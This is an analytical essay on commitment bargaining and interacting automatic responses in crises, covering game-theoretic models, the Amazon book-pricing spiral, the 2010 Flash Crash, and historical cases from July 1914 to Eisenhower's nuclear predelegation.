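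Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* considers the opposite extreme, in which both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero. In this model, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for an efficient division. Weak commitments therefore do little damage, which fits the *q*² result.

### Commitments that never fail

But if B's attempt to claim everything is certain to succeed, A gains nothing by trying to commit too, and she saves *c* by staying flexible. The game is Chicken again, and Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. In two, one side commits and takes the whole pie. In the third, each side commits with some probability and conflict is likely.

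A simplified version, in which each side either claims everything or stays flexible, shows how likely. Let *p* be the probability that the other side commits. Committing wins the whole pie with probability 1 − *p* and costs *c*. Staying flexible wins half the pie with the same probability. The two are equally good when

(1 − *p*)/2 = *c*

If *c* is 0.01, then *p* is 0.98 and the two sides collide 96% of the time. A low *c* is therefore especially dangerous when nothing determines which side should commit. An earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concludes that the only alternative to damaging conflict in such a setting is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

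These models probably overstate how readily governments would risk a war, because they give conflict and complete surrender the same payoff of zero. Suppose instead that conflict gives each side −1, and *q* is still 0.8. If B tries to commit, A now expects −0.46 from trying too and 0.1 from staying flexible, so she does better to stay flexible. In the equilibrium where neither side knows what the other will do, each tries to commit about 42% of the time, and conflict occurs about 11% of the time. The game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma only if conflict is worse than surrender by less than an eighth of the pie.

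An 11% chance of a disastrous war is still very high. But the 64% figure applies better to disputes such as strikes and failed trade talks than to nuclear threats. It could apply to a war if a government considered defeat as bad as destruction.

### Committing first or in secret

Suppose A commits to the whole pie before B decides, and B can see that the commitment has succeeded. B gets nothing whether or not he tries to commit too, so he saves the cost of trying and stays flexible. A then takes everything without conflict.

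If B sees only that A has tried to commit, he will still try to commit himself, because A's attempt might have failed. If A's attempt succeeded, the two collide 80% of the time, and A's expected share drops from 1 to 0.2. The same happens if A commits in secret. An early commitment therefore prevents a collision only if the opponent knows that it exists and that it has no loophole.

The advantage of going first also gives both sides a reason to hurry. They may then announce their standing responses on the same day, before either can take the other's commitment into account.

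A fixed order of moves can remove this problem. In Miettinen and Perea's model, both sides first commit to a minimum share, and then one of them proposes a division. The proposer sees the other side's commitment before making an offer, so she can adjust to it and gains nothing by committing herself. The responder knows this, so he commits to taking everything except the amount the proposer could expect without a deal, and she gives him that share immediately. Proposing first is therefore a disadvantage in this model.

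This works because everyone knows who will make the offer and the commitments will certainly hold for that round. In a military crisis, no rule determines which government must make the last adjustment, and if both have delegated their responses to machines, perhaps neither can make it.

### Costly but possible withdrawal

Many commitments discourage retreat without making it impossible. A leader can break a public vow, but may then suffer what political scientists call audience costs, such as a lower chance of re-election.

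Dutta finds that conflict is always possible when backing down is either free or prohibitively costly, even if both sides learn the costs. Conflict can disappear when the cost can take any value in between and both sides can observe it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If both face the same cost and neither chooses its opening demand at random, conflict disappears. If their costs are independent, it disappears as long as high costs are likely enough.

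A greedy demand leaves the opponent less reason to concede. Suppose A demands 0.8 and B demands 0.6, and conceding costs either of them 0.3. If A concedes, she gets the 0.4 that B has left, which is worth 0.1 after the cost. If B concedes, he gets only 0.2, which is worth −0.1. B therefore sticks to his demand, and A has to concede because she asked for more. Since each side wants to have the smaller demand, incompatible demands don't last.

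Dutta illustrates public costs with the Indian activist Anna Hazare, who clashed with his government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When both sides took their positions, neither could be sure which way public opinion would go. Rallies and polls soon showed that Hazare had enormous support and would lose credibility by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down.

A machine that can't be overridden is closer to the all-or-nothing case than to this one. It doesn't become more likely to yield as the opponent's demand becomes more reasonable, so the opponent gains less by moderating that demand. Dutta's result therefore favours responses that someone can withdraw by accepting a penalty both sides can see.

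Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargaining in which the two sides can try again after an impasse, and the penalty for backing down rises with the amount conceded. In this model, bargainers who can always renegotiate to avoid a wasteful delay agree at once. In other equilibria, they start with extreme demands and soften them over time, and the only loss is the delay. If two standing military responses destroy what the sides are arguing about, there is no such second round.

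Miettinen and Vanberg extend the problem to three or more parties. If every party must consent to a deal, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay worsens as the number of parties grows. If the deal can go ahead without one of them, the problem disappears, because a party that demands too much may be left out. States negotiating a treaty can use this remedy, but it helps less against a standing response, because a state can start a fight without anyone else's consent.

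### Rules that depend on each other's rules

The commitments described so far are unconditional, meaning each side fixes its demand regardless of the other's. Conditional commitments can instead make cooperation stable, even if the two sides meet only once.

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) has each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where *q* is 0.8, each side could submit this rule:

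*If the other side's program is identical to this one, stay flexible. Otherwise, try to commit to the whole pie.*

If A and B both submit this program, both stay flexible and each get 0.5. If B submits a program that tries to take everything, A's program detects the difference and also tries to take everything, so B gets 0.18. If B submits a different program that stays flexible, he gets 0.1. So B does best by submitting the same program as A.

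Kalai and colleagues showed in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) that, in two-player games generally, suitable conditional commitments can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure against the other's harshest response. In the example, that minimum is 0.18 for each side. These players benefit by making their actions depend on each other's rules, whereas Schelling's driver wins by making his action independent of his opponent's.

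Conditional rules easily become circular when each depends on the other. If two shops each promise to charge a dollar less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two sides each have a rule to hold fire whenever the other's rule will hold fire, both rules are satisfied if both sides hold fire, but also if both sides fire. If each side uses a program that runs the other's program to determine what it will do, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

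Tennenholtz's rule avoids the regress by comparing the two programs' texts, so neither program has to predict what the other will do. But this makes the rule fragile, because two programs that would behave identically won't cooperate if one contains an extra comma. Kalai and colleagues instead restrict the available commitments so that every pair produces a definite result. Someone has to draw up that restricted list, and both sides have to accept it.

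A government using such a rule would also have to verify that the program it had read was the one controlling the other side's weapons, that nobody could replace it after the inspection, that no general could override it, and that no second system existed elsewhere. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is unlikely to show an enemy its source code, which is a serious obstacle to this verification.

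A partial version may be more practical. Two governments could let inspectors confirm one feature, such as a delay before launch, without revealing the rest. However, each government's response would then depend on only part of the other's rule, so the theorem would no longer guarantee the result.

Even perfect verification would leave a coordination problem. In the example, conditional rules can support an even split, but they can also support any other division that gives each side at least 0.18. A might submit a program that cooperates only if the division is 60–40 in her favour, while B submits one that requires 60–40 in his. Neither condition is met, so both sides try to take everything. They now disagree about the rules instead of the demands, and the result is again joint execution.

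### An experiment with 12 euros

Two sides can avoid incompatible commitments if they expect the same division. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested what people do when they can commit before dividing money. They paired 288 students in Jena, Germany, to divide 12 euros. One member of each pair proposed a division and the other could reject it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner each round.

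The experiment had three treatments, with 96 people in each. One was an ultimatum game in which nobody could commit. In another, only the responder could commit to a minimum share before the proposal, and in the third, both players could. The commitments always held, and nobody could withdraw them.

| Who could commit | Predicted shares (proposer, responder) | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
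| Nobody | 12, 0 | Proposers offered about 40% on average, and responders often rejected low offers |
| Responder only | 2, 10 | Responders committed to about half or slightly more |
| Both | 2, 10 | Almost everyone came to commit to 5 or 6 euros |

The predictions assume that people care only about their own money. They also assume that a proposer who can commit will choose not to because, as in Miettinen and Perea's model, she can see the responder's commitment and adjust her offer. But the proposers did commit, and by the final round their commitments were statistically indistinguishable from the responders'.

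Responders used their power to commit, but cautiously. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, and none of them committed to the 10 euros that theory predicted. They earned about 1.24 euros more per round than responders in the ultimatum game. When only the responder could commit, the two sides' earnings were essentially the same. (Chlaß and Miettinen's conclusion says that responders earned more than proposers in this treatment, but their results do not support this.)

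When both participants could commit, demands that added up to more than 12 automatically ended the negotiation, and some pairs failed this way in the early rounds. As participants gained experience, their demands converged, and by the late rounds pairs in both commitment treatments earned nearly 100% of the available money. In the last round, agreement was more likely than in the ultimatum game, by about 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and about 26 points when both could.

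A taste for equal shares can't fully explain this, because proposers in the ultimatum game asked for much more than half. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the evidence better. A responder who commits to half prevents a selfish offer but still leaves the proposer a good outcome, so the proposer has less reason to retaliate. Participants who tended to reason about equal rights in a separate questionnaire behaved more in line with this explanation.

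The experiment is good evidence that two irrevocable commitments don't have to conflict. It doesn't test the *q*² result, however, because every commitment was certain to succeed, so a player who expected the other to claim 6 euros had nothing to gain by claiming 7.

The participants also had an unusually easy target, because half of 12 euros is 6. But there was a second reasonable idea of fairness. The proposer was sure of 2 euros without a deal, so the pair had 10 euros to gain, and dividing that gain equally would give the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If a proposer committed to 7 and a responder committed to 6, both demands would be defensible, but they would total 13 euros and there would be no deal.

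Governments in a territorial dispute may disagree about much more than one euro in twelve. One may base its claim on a treaty and the other on the people who live in the area. A capital city or a holy site may also be impossible to divide. Even if each government commits only to a demand it considers fair, the two demands may be incompatible. The existing border can sometimes serve the same purpose as the even split, because both sides can see it and each expects the other to defend it, but it doesn't help when the border itself is in dispute.

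The students also learned from failures that cost them a few euros each. Chlaß and Miettinen mention another experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they would learn of the proposer's commitment first. If people tend to overlook the risk of collision until they experience it, two governments installing irrevocable responses for the first time may behave more like the students in the early rounds than the late ones.

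## How do two automatic responses escalate?

Two standing responses can trigger each other repeatedly, unlike two incompatible commitments, which collide once. Whether the exchange grows or fades depends on how large each response is compared with the act it answers.

### Reaction multipliers

That ratio is a side's reaction multiplier. If A responds with an act *a* times as large as B's last one, and B responds with an act *b* times as large as A's, each full round multiplies the size of the acts by *ab*. The exchange grows if *ab* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the table, B opens with an act of size 10, and *a* is always 1.5.

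| Size of B's act | *b* = 0.6, so *ab* = 0.9 | *b* = 0.8, so *ab* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening act | 10 | 10 |
| After 5 rounds | 5.9 | 24.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 3.5 | 61.9 |
| After 20 rounds | 1.2 | 383 |

B answers with less than it received in both columns, but a multiplier of 0.8 isn't low enough to stop the exchange from growing. B's multiplier would have to be below 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

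An exchange that fades can still do a lot of damage. Both sides' acts add up to 10 × (1 + *a*)/(1 − *ab*), which is 250 in the first column, or 25 times the opening act.

Automation matters here mainly because it shortens each round. When *ab* is 1.2, a thousandfold increase takes 38 rounds. Leaders have 38 days to notice the escalation if military staffs need a day for each round, but 38 seconds if machines complete a round every second.

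### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011 a biologist in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The prices of both new copies rose over the following days, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Ten rounds from the first day's prices bring the more expensive copy to $23.7 million, which matches the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April.

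Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. Either program would have passed a test against a rival with a fixed price. If profnath had stayed at $100, for example, bordeebook would have gone to $127.06 and stopped. Prices kept growing only because the two rules were combined, and given profnath's rule, any bordeebook premium above about 0.17% would have caused this.

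Neither program had an upper limit, so the prices rose until a person noticed. Profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. The pricing rules apparently did not change. By 23 April the price had climbed back to $237.19, according to Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*.

### Trying to hit back equally hard

The booksellers' owners chose their multipliers, but people can also apply a multiplier above 1 when trying to match what they received. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment with six pairs of volunteers. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's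 instructions.

The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. Over eight turns it increased by 3.2 newtons. If both people have a multiplier of 1.38, their product *ab* is about 1.9, so the force nearly doubles in each full round.

A second experiment looked for the cause. Twelve other people felt a motor press on a finger and then tried to reproduce the force on themselves. They consistently pressed too hard when they used the other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues propose that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and reduces them, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

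These are small experiments on a bodily sensation, and they can't explain how a government judges the size of an air strike. But other measurement errors would have the same effect. Suppose each of two governments counts all its own losses but learns of only four-fifths of its enemy's. If each tries to even the score, it will inflict 1.25 times what it suffered, and each round of two strikes will multiply the damage by about 1.56, even though both governments are only trying to match each other.

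The joystick result gives some reason to expect a well-calibrated machine to match an attack more accurately than an angry person would. But the researchers didn't run the tit-for-tat exchange with joysticks, and a machine with a measurement error would make the same error on every turn.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

In the examples so far, each side reacts only to the other's last act. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, also allowed for the burden of arming and for hostility that exists anyway. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for two countries, A and B:

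d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *G*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *H*

- *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these levels change.
- *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- *α* and *β* measure "fatigue", the extent to which a country's existing arms discourage it from adding more.
- *G* and *H* stand for "grievance", which makes a country arm even if its rival has nothing. (Richardson used small letters for these.)

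At an equilibrium neither level changes. Setting both left-hand sides to zero and solving gives

*x*\* = (*βG* + *kH*)/(*αβ* − *kl*)

and a matching expression for *y*\*. The equilibrium is stable if the two countries return to it after a disturbance. Let *X* and *Y* be their distances from it. The grievance terms cancel, which leaves

d*X*/d*t* = *kY* − *αX* and d*Y*/d*t* = *lX* − *βY*

Suppose both distances grow or shrink at the same rate *λ*, so that each is proportional to e^(*λt*). Substituting this into the two equations gives

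(*λ* + *α*)(*λ* + *β*) = *kl*

or *λ*² + (*α* + *β*)*λ* + (*αβ* − *kl*) = 0. This equation has two real solutions, which add up to −(*α* + *β*) and whose product is *αβ* − *kl*. If *αβ* is greater than *kl*, both solutions are negative and any disturbance dies away. If *αβ* is smaller, one solution is positive and the disturbance grows. The condition for stability is therefore

*kl* < *αβ*

This is the earlier rule in another form. If B kept its arms at a fixed level *y*, A would eventually settle at (*ky* + *G*)/*α*, so each extra unit of B's arms leads A to add *k*/*α* units. A's long-run reaction multiplier is therefore *k*/*α*, and B's is *l*/*β*. The race is stable when the product of the two multipliers is below 1.

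Suppose fatigue is 0.2 a year and grievance is 10 for both countries, and that they react equally strongly to each other.

| Reaction (*k* = *l*) | Where each country's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 200 |
| 0.19 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | Nowhere: they end up growing by about 5% a year |

A stable race can therefore still be enormously expensive, and close to the limit a slight increase in suspicion has a large effect.

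Smith points out that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even if every pair of them would be stable. Suppose each country's multiplier towards each of the others is 0.6. For any two countries alone, the product of the multipliers is 0.36, so the pair is stable. With three, each country reacts to the combined arms of the other two, so when all of them arm together each has an effective multiplier of 1.2, and the race is unstable. A designer who has checked a standing response against each rival separately could miss this instability.

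Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, and he took this as support. But pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence, can also produce exponential growth, as can both countries reacting to a third. Smith concludes that data over time provide limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Smith also warns that researchers have so much choice over what to measure, and how, that they can keep searching until they find support for what they already believed.

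One reason for the poor fit may be that governments change their minds. Smith quotes Richardson's description of the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Two standing responses fit that description better than two governments do, because their owners did the thinking beforehand. The equations also describe levels of arms, not attacks. Richardson suggested that a runaway arms race could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

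### False alarms that set off other alarms

Two countries' warning systems can affect each other even if they aren't physically connected. If country A goes on alert by mistake, its bombers may disperse and its submarines put to sea. Country B's sensors detect this, B goes on alert too, and A's sensors then detect B's preparations.

Suppose each alert causes *g* further alerts on average. One false alarm then leads to *g* alerts at the next step, *g*² at the step after that, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the expected total, including the original false alarm, is

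1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

The total is two alerts if *g* is 0.5 and ten if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and something outside the model has to end the chain.

The formula assumes that *g* is the same for every alert, however many have come before. Real operators might grow sceptical after the third alert, which would lower *g*, or become frightened, which would raise it. The formula also assumes that every alert counts separately, but a country already on full alert may have no higher level to go to. It also counts all alerts equally, however serious they are.

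When chains average ten alerts, some are also much longer. Suppose each alert causes one further alert with probability *g*, and otherwise causes none. The chance that a chain goes beyond 20 alerts is then *g*²⁰, which is about one in a million if *g* is 0.5 and about one in eight if *g* is 0.9. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the average chain only five times as long, but makes a chain of more than 20 alerts over a hundred thousand times as likely.

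The two sides may not be equally likely to react to each other's alerts. If each of A's alerts sets off one of B's with probability *u*, and each of B's sets off one of A's with probability *v*, a false alarm that starts with A leads to an average of (1 + *u*)/(1 − *uv*) alerts, including the first. With *u* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.2, that is only about 2.3 alerts. One side that seldom reacts can keep the chains short, just as one restrained side can stop an exchange of blows from growing.

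Coupling also makes faults harder to find. Suppose each country's own equipment produces one false alarm a year, and *g* is 0.9 in both directions. Each country will then have ten alerts a year, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. When A's engineers investigate their ten, they will trace only one to a faulty sensor. In the other nine, A's sensors correctly detected that B had raised its readiness, but B was not preparing an attack. Better sensors would not directly prevent those nine alerts, and might make them more frequent by detecting B's raised readiness more reliably.

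The danger of a chain of alerts depends on what the forces do while on alert. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for strategic forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when they receive a warning.

### Striking first out of fear

A country may also attack without any alarm, only because it expects the other to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether rational players could be trapped this way. Small initial chances of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side fears what the other fears. In one of his examples, a householder meets a burglar at night and both have guns. Each might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps for the same reason.

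The version in Schelling's book, *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1980), uses these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both sides like peace best. Unlike in Chicken, a player who expects the other to attack does better by attacking too, with a payoff of 0 instead of −0.5, so each side has a reason to attack if it fears the other will.

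Let *p* be the chance that B attacks. Let *w* be the value of attacking alone, which is 0.5 in the table, and −*w* the value of being caught waiting. A expects (1 − *p*) − *pw* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*w* from attacking. Waiting is better if

*p* < 1 − *w*

When *w* is 0.5, A should wait unless B is at least 50% likely to attack. When *w* is 0.9, so that a surprise attack is nearly as good as peace, a 10% chance that B will attack is enough to make A strike first.

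In Schelling's analysis, each side has some chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, because of irrationality, an accident or a mistake about what it wants, and both sides know both chances. He found that their fears don't feed on each other, though he had expected them to. If both chances are below 1 − *w*, both sides can see that neither has a reason to strike first, so the danger stays at its original level. If either side's chance is above that limit, the other side attacks to protect itself, and the first, knowing this, attacks too. When *w* is 0.5, a 49% chance of an accidental attack on each side changes neither side's decision, but raising one side's chance to 51% makes war certain.

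He got a different result for people who act out of fear instead of calculation. If the householder's fear makes him more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened, which frightens the householder further. A simple version has the same arithmetic as the false alarms. Let *s* be each side's initial chance of attacking, and suppose each percentage point in one side's chance adds *c* points to the other's. Both chances settle at *s*/(1 − *c*). If *s* is 2% and *c* is 0.9, they rise to 20%.

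A program that raises its own readiness in proportion to the other side's works like the nervous householder, even if calm people wrote it. Such programs can also make it rational for calm leaders to strike first. Suppose *w* is 0.85, so that leaders on both sides will wait as long as the chance of being attacked is below 15%. They would wait at the original 2%, but not if their automatic systems raise the chance to 20%.

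The formula also implies that a country can gain from being worse at surprise attack. Suppose *w* is 0.9, but a surprise attack succeeds only one time in three and otherwise ends as if both sides had attacked. Attacking a side that waits is then worth 0.3 on average, and the limit rises from 10% to 70%. Schelling concludes that a country may even benefit from paying to improve its enemy's alert system, since an enemy who can't be surprised has less to fear. That conclusion applies to a system that reliably detects real attacks, but one prone to false alarms would raise *p*.

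### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Military records of interacting automatic rules are rare, but stock exchanges keep very detailed ones. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss that day. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in a report that MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

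Investors were already nervous about European government debt. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

1. At 2:32 a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
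2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price fell by about 3%. Trading volume rose, so the selling program sold faster.
4. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began reselling contracts to each other. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%.
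5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

The selling program treated volume as evidence that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume came from machines trading the same contracts among themselves. If each contract the program sold had led to ten trades in the next minute, it would have sold another 0.9 of a contract in response. At twelve trades, it would have sold another 1.08, and each round of selling would have been larger than the last. The actual number of trades each sale caused is unknown, because not all of the trading was a reaction to the program.

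The same company had once sold at least as many contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, compared with 20 minutes for the whole sale on 6 May.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every account that traded the contract over four days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of buying and selling when prices fell. The 16 accounts they classified as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell sharply, while slower intermediaries kept what they had bought until after the pause. The evidence fits a crash in which the fast traders' programs kept following their usual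 rules in a market where those rules had become harmful, although it can't show how far prices would have fallen without these traders.

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. Some selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The selling program continued until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its sales alone can't explain the fall. The timing suggests the pause helped, but a single event can't prove it, since buyers might have returned at that price anyway.

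Other pauses seem to have made matters worse. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares had programs that stopped trading after a large price movement. When many of these programs stopped at about the same time, few buyers remained, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchange's pause stopped everyone's trades at once, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sellers' orders kept arriving.

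The comparison with war is useful for how the rules interacted, but the two cases differ in what limits escalation. When a price falls, bargain hunters push it back up. Nothing similar reverses the destruction of a city, which may give the country that lost it a reason to hit back harder. But armies run out of missiles, so the constant multipliers in the models can't continue for long in a real war.

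The exchange could also halt all the traders at once, under rules they had accepted in advance. Two governments at war have no such authority over them, and a side that stops firing for five seconds can't assume that the other will stop too. Five seconds gave computers and traders enough time to adjust their orders, but a government would need far longer to find out whether an attack had happened.

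After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m., so the people who had sold shares for a penny got them back.

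## What do the historical cases show?

Exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the Flash Crash, but a missile strike cannot be undone. It therefore mattered a great deal in each of the cases below whether a person could still stop the response after it was triggered.

| Case | What leaders delegated | Trigger | Did the opponent react to the rule? | Who could still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
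| July 1914 | Mobilisation timetables | A rival's mobilisation | Yes, each army planned around the others | Monarchs and ministers, until troops crossed a border |
| Eisenhower's instructions | Use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear attack and no contact with Washington | No, the rule was secret | The commander, and in some cases bomber crews |
| Cuba, 1962 | Air defence, perhaps also tactical nuclear weapons | American attack | No, the Americans did not know the orders | Soviet officers on the island |
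| Petrov, 1983 | Judging a missile warning | Satellite signal | No, sunlight caused the signal | Petrov, then the Soviet leadership |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Identifying a target | Radar track | No, an airliner caused the track | The missile operator |
| Iran, 2026 | Attacks under general instructions | War and a disrupted leadership | Unclear, though Israel kept killing leaders | Local commanders |
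| Korea | Nuclear retaliation | Attack on the leadership or command system | Yes, on both sides | Kim Jong Un, then his nuclear officers |

### July 1914

By 1914 the armies of continental Europe had detailed timetables for calling up reservists and moving them to the borders by rail. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Under its Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would try to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its forces. If Russia got a head start, Germany would have to divide its army and the plan would fail, so Russian mobilisation would in effect trigger German mobilisation. The Russian army could mobilise and then wait behind its border, but the German plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days.

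The crisis began when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June. Its last stage went as follows:

1. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on secret preparations that would let it mobilise faster.
2. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which Russia supported.
3. On 29 July the Tsar approved general mobilisation, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and allowed only a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary.
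4. On 30 July he changed his mind again and ordered general mobilisation.
5. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop. On 1 August it mobilised and declared war.

The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that "the pull of military schedules" dragged leaders into war as they tried to back away. Marc Trachtenberg objects in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) that this account excuses the politicians. He argues that the Russian government would have had no reason to hide its early preparations if it had thought they were harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended using diplomacy to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July 1914 the French urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations, but to continue them anyway. German intelligence had already noticed the preparations. Moltke, the chief of the German general staff,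 warned on 28 July that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut the negotiations short, but he points out that the military danger had also started them. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. He changed course when he learned of the partial mobilisation, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Russia's measures convinced him that he needed a deal, but they also convinced his generals that they needed to move quickly, and Trachtenberg thinks either effect could have decided the outcome.

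People could still interrupt the plans late. After the Tsar's first cancellation, his chief of staff, Yanushkevich, told the foreign minister that once he had a new order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel that one too. The mobilisation plan contained no such commitment, so he had to improvise one. On 1 August the Kaiser, who wrongly believed that Britain had offered to stay neutral, told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. The Kaiser still held back the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, until he learned that there was no British offer. A general who had worked on the army's railway plans later published a book arguing that the trains could have gone east.

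Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, thinks the order of the mobilisations hardly matters. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. If he is right, Russia's mobilisation gave Germany a pretext, and the war would probably have come even without it. Historians have disagreed about this for a century. There is good evidence that the mobilisation timetables left less time for a settlement, but much weaker evidence that they caused a war nobody had chosen to risk.

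Mistaken beliefs about warfare may have mattered as much as the timetables. Van Evera (1984) emphasises that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win quickly, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, this belief makes even a small suspicion of attack dangerous.

### How many wars begin this way?

Fear of an imminent attack seems to have caused few wars. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) classifies three of 67 wars between states since 1816, or about 4.5%, as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

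His coding rules keep the number low. He counts a war as pre-emptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. This excludes wars in which that fear was a secondary motive, as well as preventive wars, in which a government attacks because it expects to be weaker in a few years.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts the two kinds together and finds that they make up 29% of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, or about 23 wars. Other coding rules give 19% to 33%. These figures are compatible with Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars, since most of the 23 could be preventive. But the boundary is hard to draw even for his best-known example, the First World War. Trachtenberg and Copeland agree that fear of Russia's future strength influenced Germany in 1914. If that was the main motive, the war was preventive and Reiter's count falls to two.

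His count is good evidence that governments seldom go to war purely out of fear of an imminent attack. One reason is that striking first is politically damaging. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but she rejected a pre-emptive air strike because she thought Israel would lose American support. A standing response would have held back for this reason only if its designer had anticipated the political damage. The count is therefore less reassuring about automatic systems than about governments. It also leaves out crises in which fear nearly led to war, and exchanges of fire too small to count as wars.

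### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

In 1956 the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* treated nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary American arsenal and left any advance authorisation to the president. Eisenhower was already granting such authorisation. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions, traces Eisenhower's first decisions to the mid-1950s, when he approved rules for using nuclear weapons in air defence. The general guidelines of 1957 led to further planning by the State and Defense Departments. In late 1959 Eisenhower approved detailed instructions for the top commanders, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

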